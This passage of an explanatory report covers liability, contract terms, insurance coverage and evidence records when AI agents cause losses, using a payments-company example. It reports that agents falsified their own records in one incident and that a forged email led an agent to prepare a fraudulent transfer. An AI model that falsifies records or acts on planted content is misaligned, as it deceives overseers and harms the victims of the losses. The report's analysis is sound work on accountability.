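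Stanciuc reports that a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, and Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, also puts the responsibility on developers. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

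Contracts, by contrast, are shifting the risk to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some US banks want customers who give agents access to their accounts to bear the losses. A Treasury nominee declined to tell senators who should pay in such cases.

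A contract term of this kind divides the cost only between the companies that agreed to it, so the owner of a hacked website can still sue the developer. Congress could also restrict such terms. *S. 2937* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin, covers the liability of both developers and deployers and has a separate part on "unconscionable liability limitations". Until something like it passes, the payments company should read its contract before assuming that its provider will pay anything.

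### What insurers will pay for

A company may be liable for a loss it has no insurance for, or it may have insurance that never pays because nobody can show that the company did anything wrong. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, reviews the insurance policies that might apply when an agent attacks another business.

| Policy | When it might pay | Main obstacle |
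|---|---|---|
| The victim's cyber policy | Someone or something gained unauthorised access | AI exclusions, which are still uncommon in these policies |
| The operator's cyber policy | It covers "system failure" and the attack fits the definition | The agent acted outside the operator's own systems |
| The operator's errors and omissions policy | The operator failed to do something others could reasonably expect of it | No identifiable wrongful act |
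| The operator's general liability policy | People with no contract with the operator bring claims | An uncertain legal basis, and blanket AI exclusions |
| Directors' and officers' policy | Directors face claims that they managed the risk badly or misled shareholders | Exclusions for AI or for deliberate conduct |

Suppose the operator chose its agent carefully, limited its permissions and monitored it, and the agent attacked someone anyway. The operator's errors and omissions policy probably wouldn't pay. But a court that required fault might not hold the operator liable either, and then the operator would need no cover and the loss would stay with the victim or the victim's insurer. The operator is worst off under strict liability, where it could owe the full amount while its policy covers only wrongful acts.

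Many policies also exclude harm that the insured party intended. Stewarts argues that an agent's seemingly deliberate attack shouldn't count as the company's intention, because intent is a human state of mind. The argument is reasonable, but Stewarts represents companies in disputes, and it isn't yet clear whether insurers will try to attribute the agent's act to the company.

Another dispute is whether thousands of agent actions count as one event or many. Suppose an agent causes 40 losses of 80,000 francs each, or 3.2 million in total. The company's insurance policy pays up to 1 million francs per event, after the company has paid the first 100,000. The insurer then owes 1 million francs if the losses count as one event, but nothing if they count as 40, because each loss is below 100,000.

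| How the insurer counts the losses | What the policy pays |
|---|---|
| 40 separate events | Nothing, since each loss is below 100,000 |
| One event | 1 million francs |
| Four attacks of ten losses each | 2.8 million francs |

The agent did the same thing in every row. An analyst who models the company's tail loss as "insured up to 1 million" could overestimate or underestimate it.

The insurance on offer is small compared with what the largest developers might owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says Munich Re's policy on errors by AI models covers at most $50 million. The head of one specialist insurer says the billions of dollars of cover that the biggest AI companies want doesn't exist. For ordinary businesses, the bigger problem may be what the industry calls silent risk, where a policy neither promises nor excludes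 cover for AI losses. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category.

Exclusions are spreading, though perhaps more slowly than Artzt and deVadoss suggest. AIG, Chubb and other insurers can use the standard exclusions for generative AI, but may not apply them to every customer. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard forms, is considering a further optional exclusion for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere. To find out whether its policies cover an agent that misuses access the company gave it, a company has to ask its insurer in writing.

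### The records a fair division needs

Whichever rule applies, the parties will argue about what the person asked for, what the agent did and who could have stopped it. Yao treats the interaction log as the main evidence. This is a timestamped record of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs and intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and changes in the system's state. An analyst also needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise, which a log of the incident can't provide.

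| Point in dispute | Records that help to settle it |
|---|---|
| What the principal authorised | The exact instructions, the permissions and spending limits, and who changed them and when |
| What led the agent to act | Tool calls, and the web pages, emails and messages from other agents that it had read |
| Whether a person could have stopped it | What the approval screen showed, how long it stayed open, and when alerts went out |
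| What each company contributed | The model version, system prompt, safeguards, warnings to users and contract terms in force that day |
| What would have happened otherwise | Losses before the company used the agent, and tests of the person, the agent and the pair |

The company that keeps the log is often one of the parties that might have to pay. Yao suggests that if the log is missing or selective, courts should infer that the missing entries would have hurt the party that controlled it, or make that party prove its case. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it, since agents falsified some of their own records during the Hugging Face incident. A full log may contain confidential messages from employees and suppliers, so the company has to decide in advance who may read it and how long to keep it.

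With good enough records, an analyst can test a cause directly. Suppose the payments company restores the agent to its state just before the fraudulent transfer, runs it 200 times without letting any money move, and finds that it prepares the same transfer in 120 runs. When the company removes a forged email from the agent's inbox, the agent prepares the transfer in only 4 runs. When the company instead restores a warning that the vendor had recently deleted from the system prompt, the agent prepares it in 30. Both the email and the deletion made the transfer much more likely. This is far better evidence of the vendor's part in the loss than an equal split would provide, but it doesn't determine what share of the 50,000 francs the vendor should pay.

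The test requires the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn or updated by the time anyone investigates. A bill described by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu would require AI companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A company that only rents access to a model can't save the weights, but it can ask for a contract that requires the developer to keep the version the company used. It can also run its own tests as soon as it discovers a loss.
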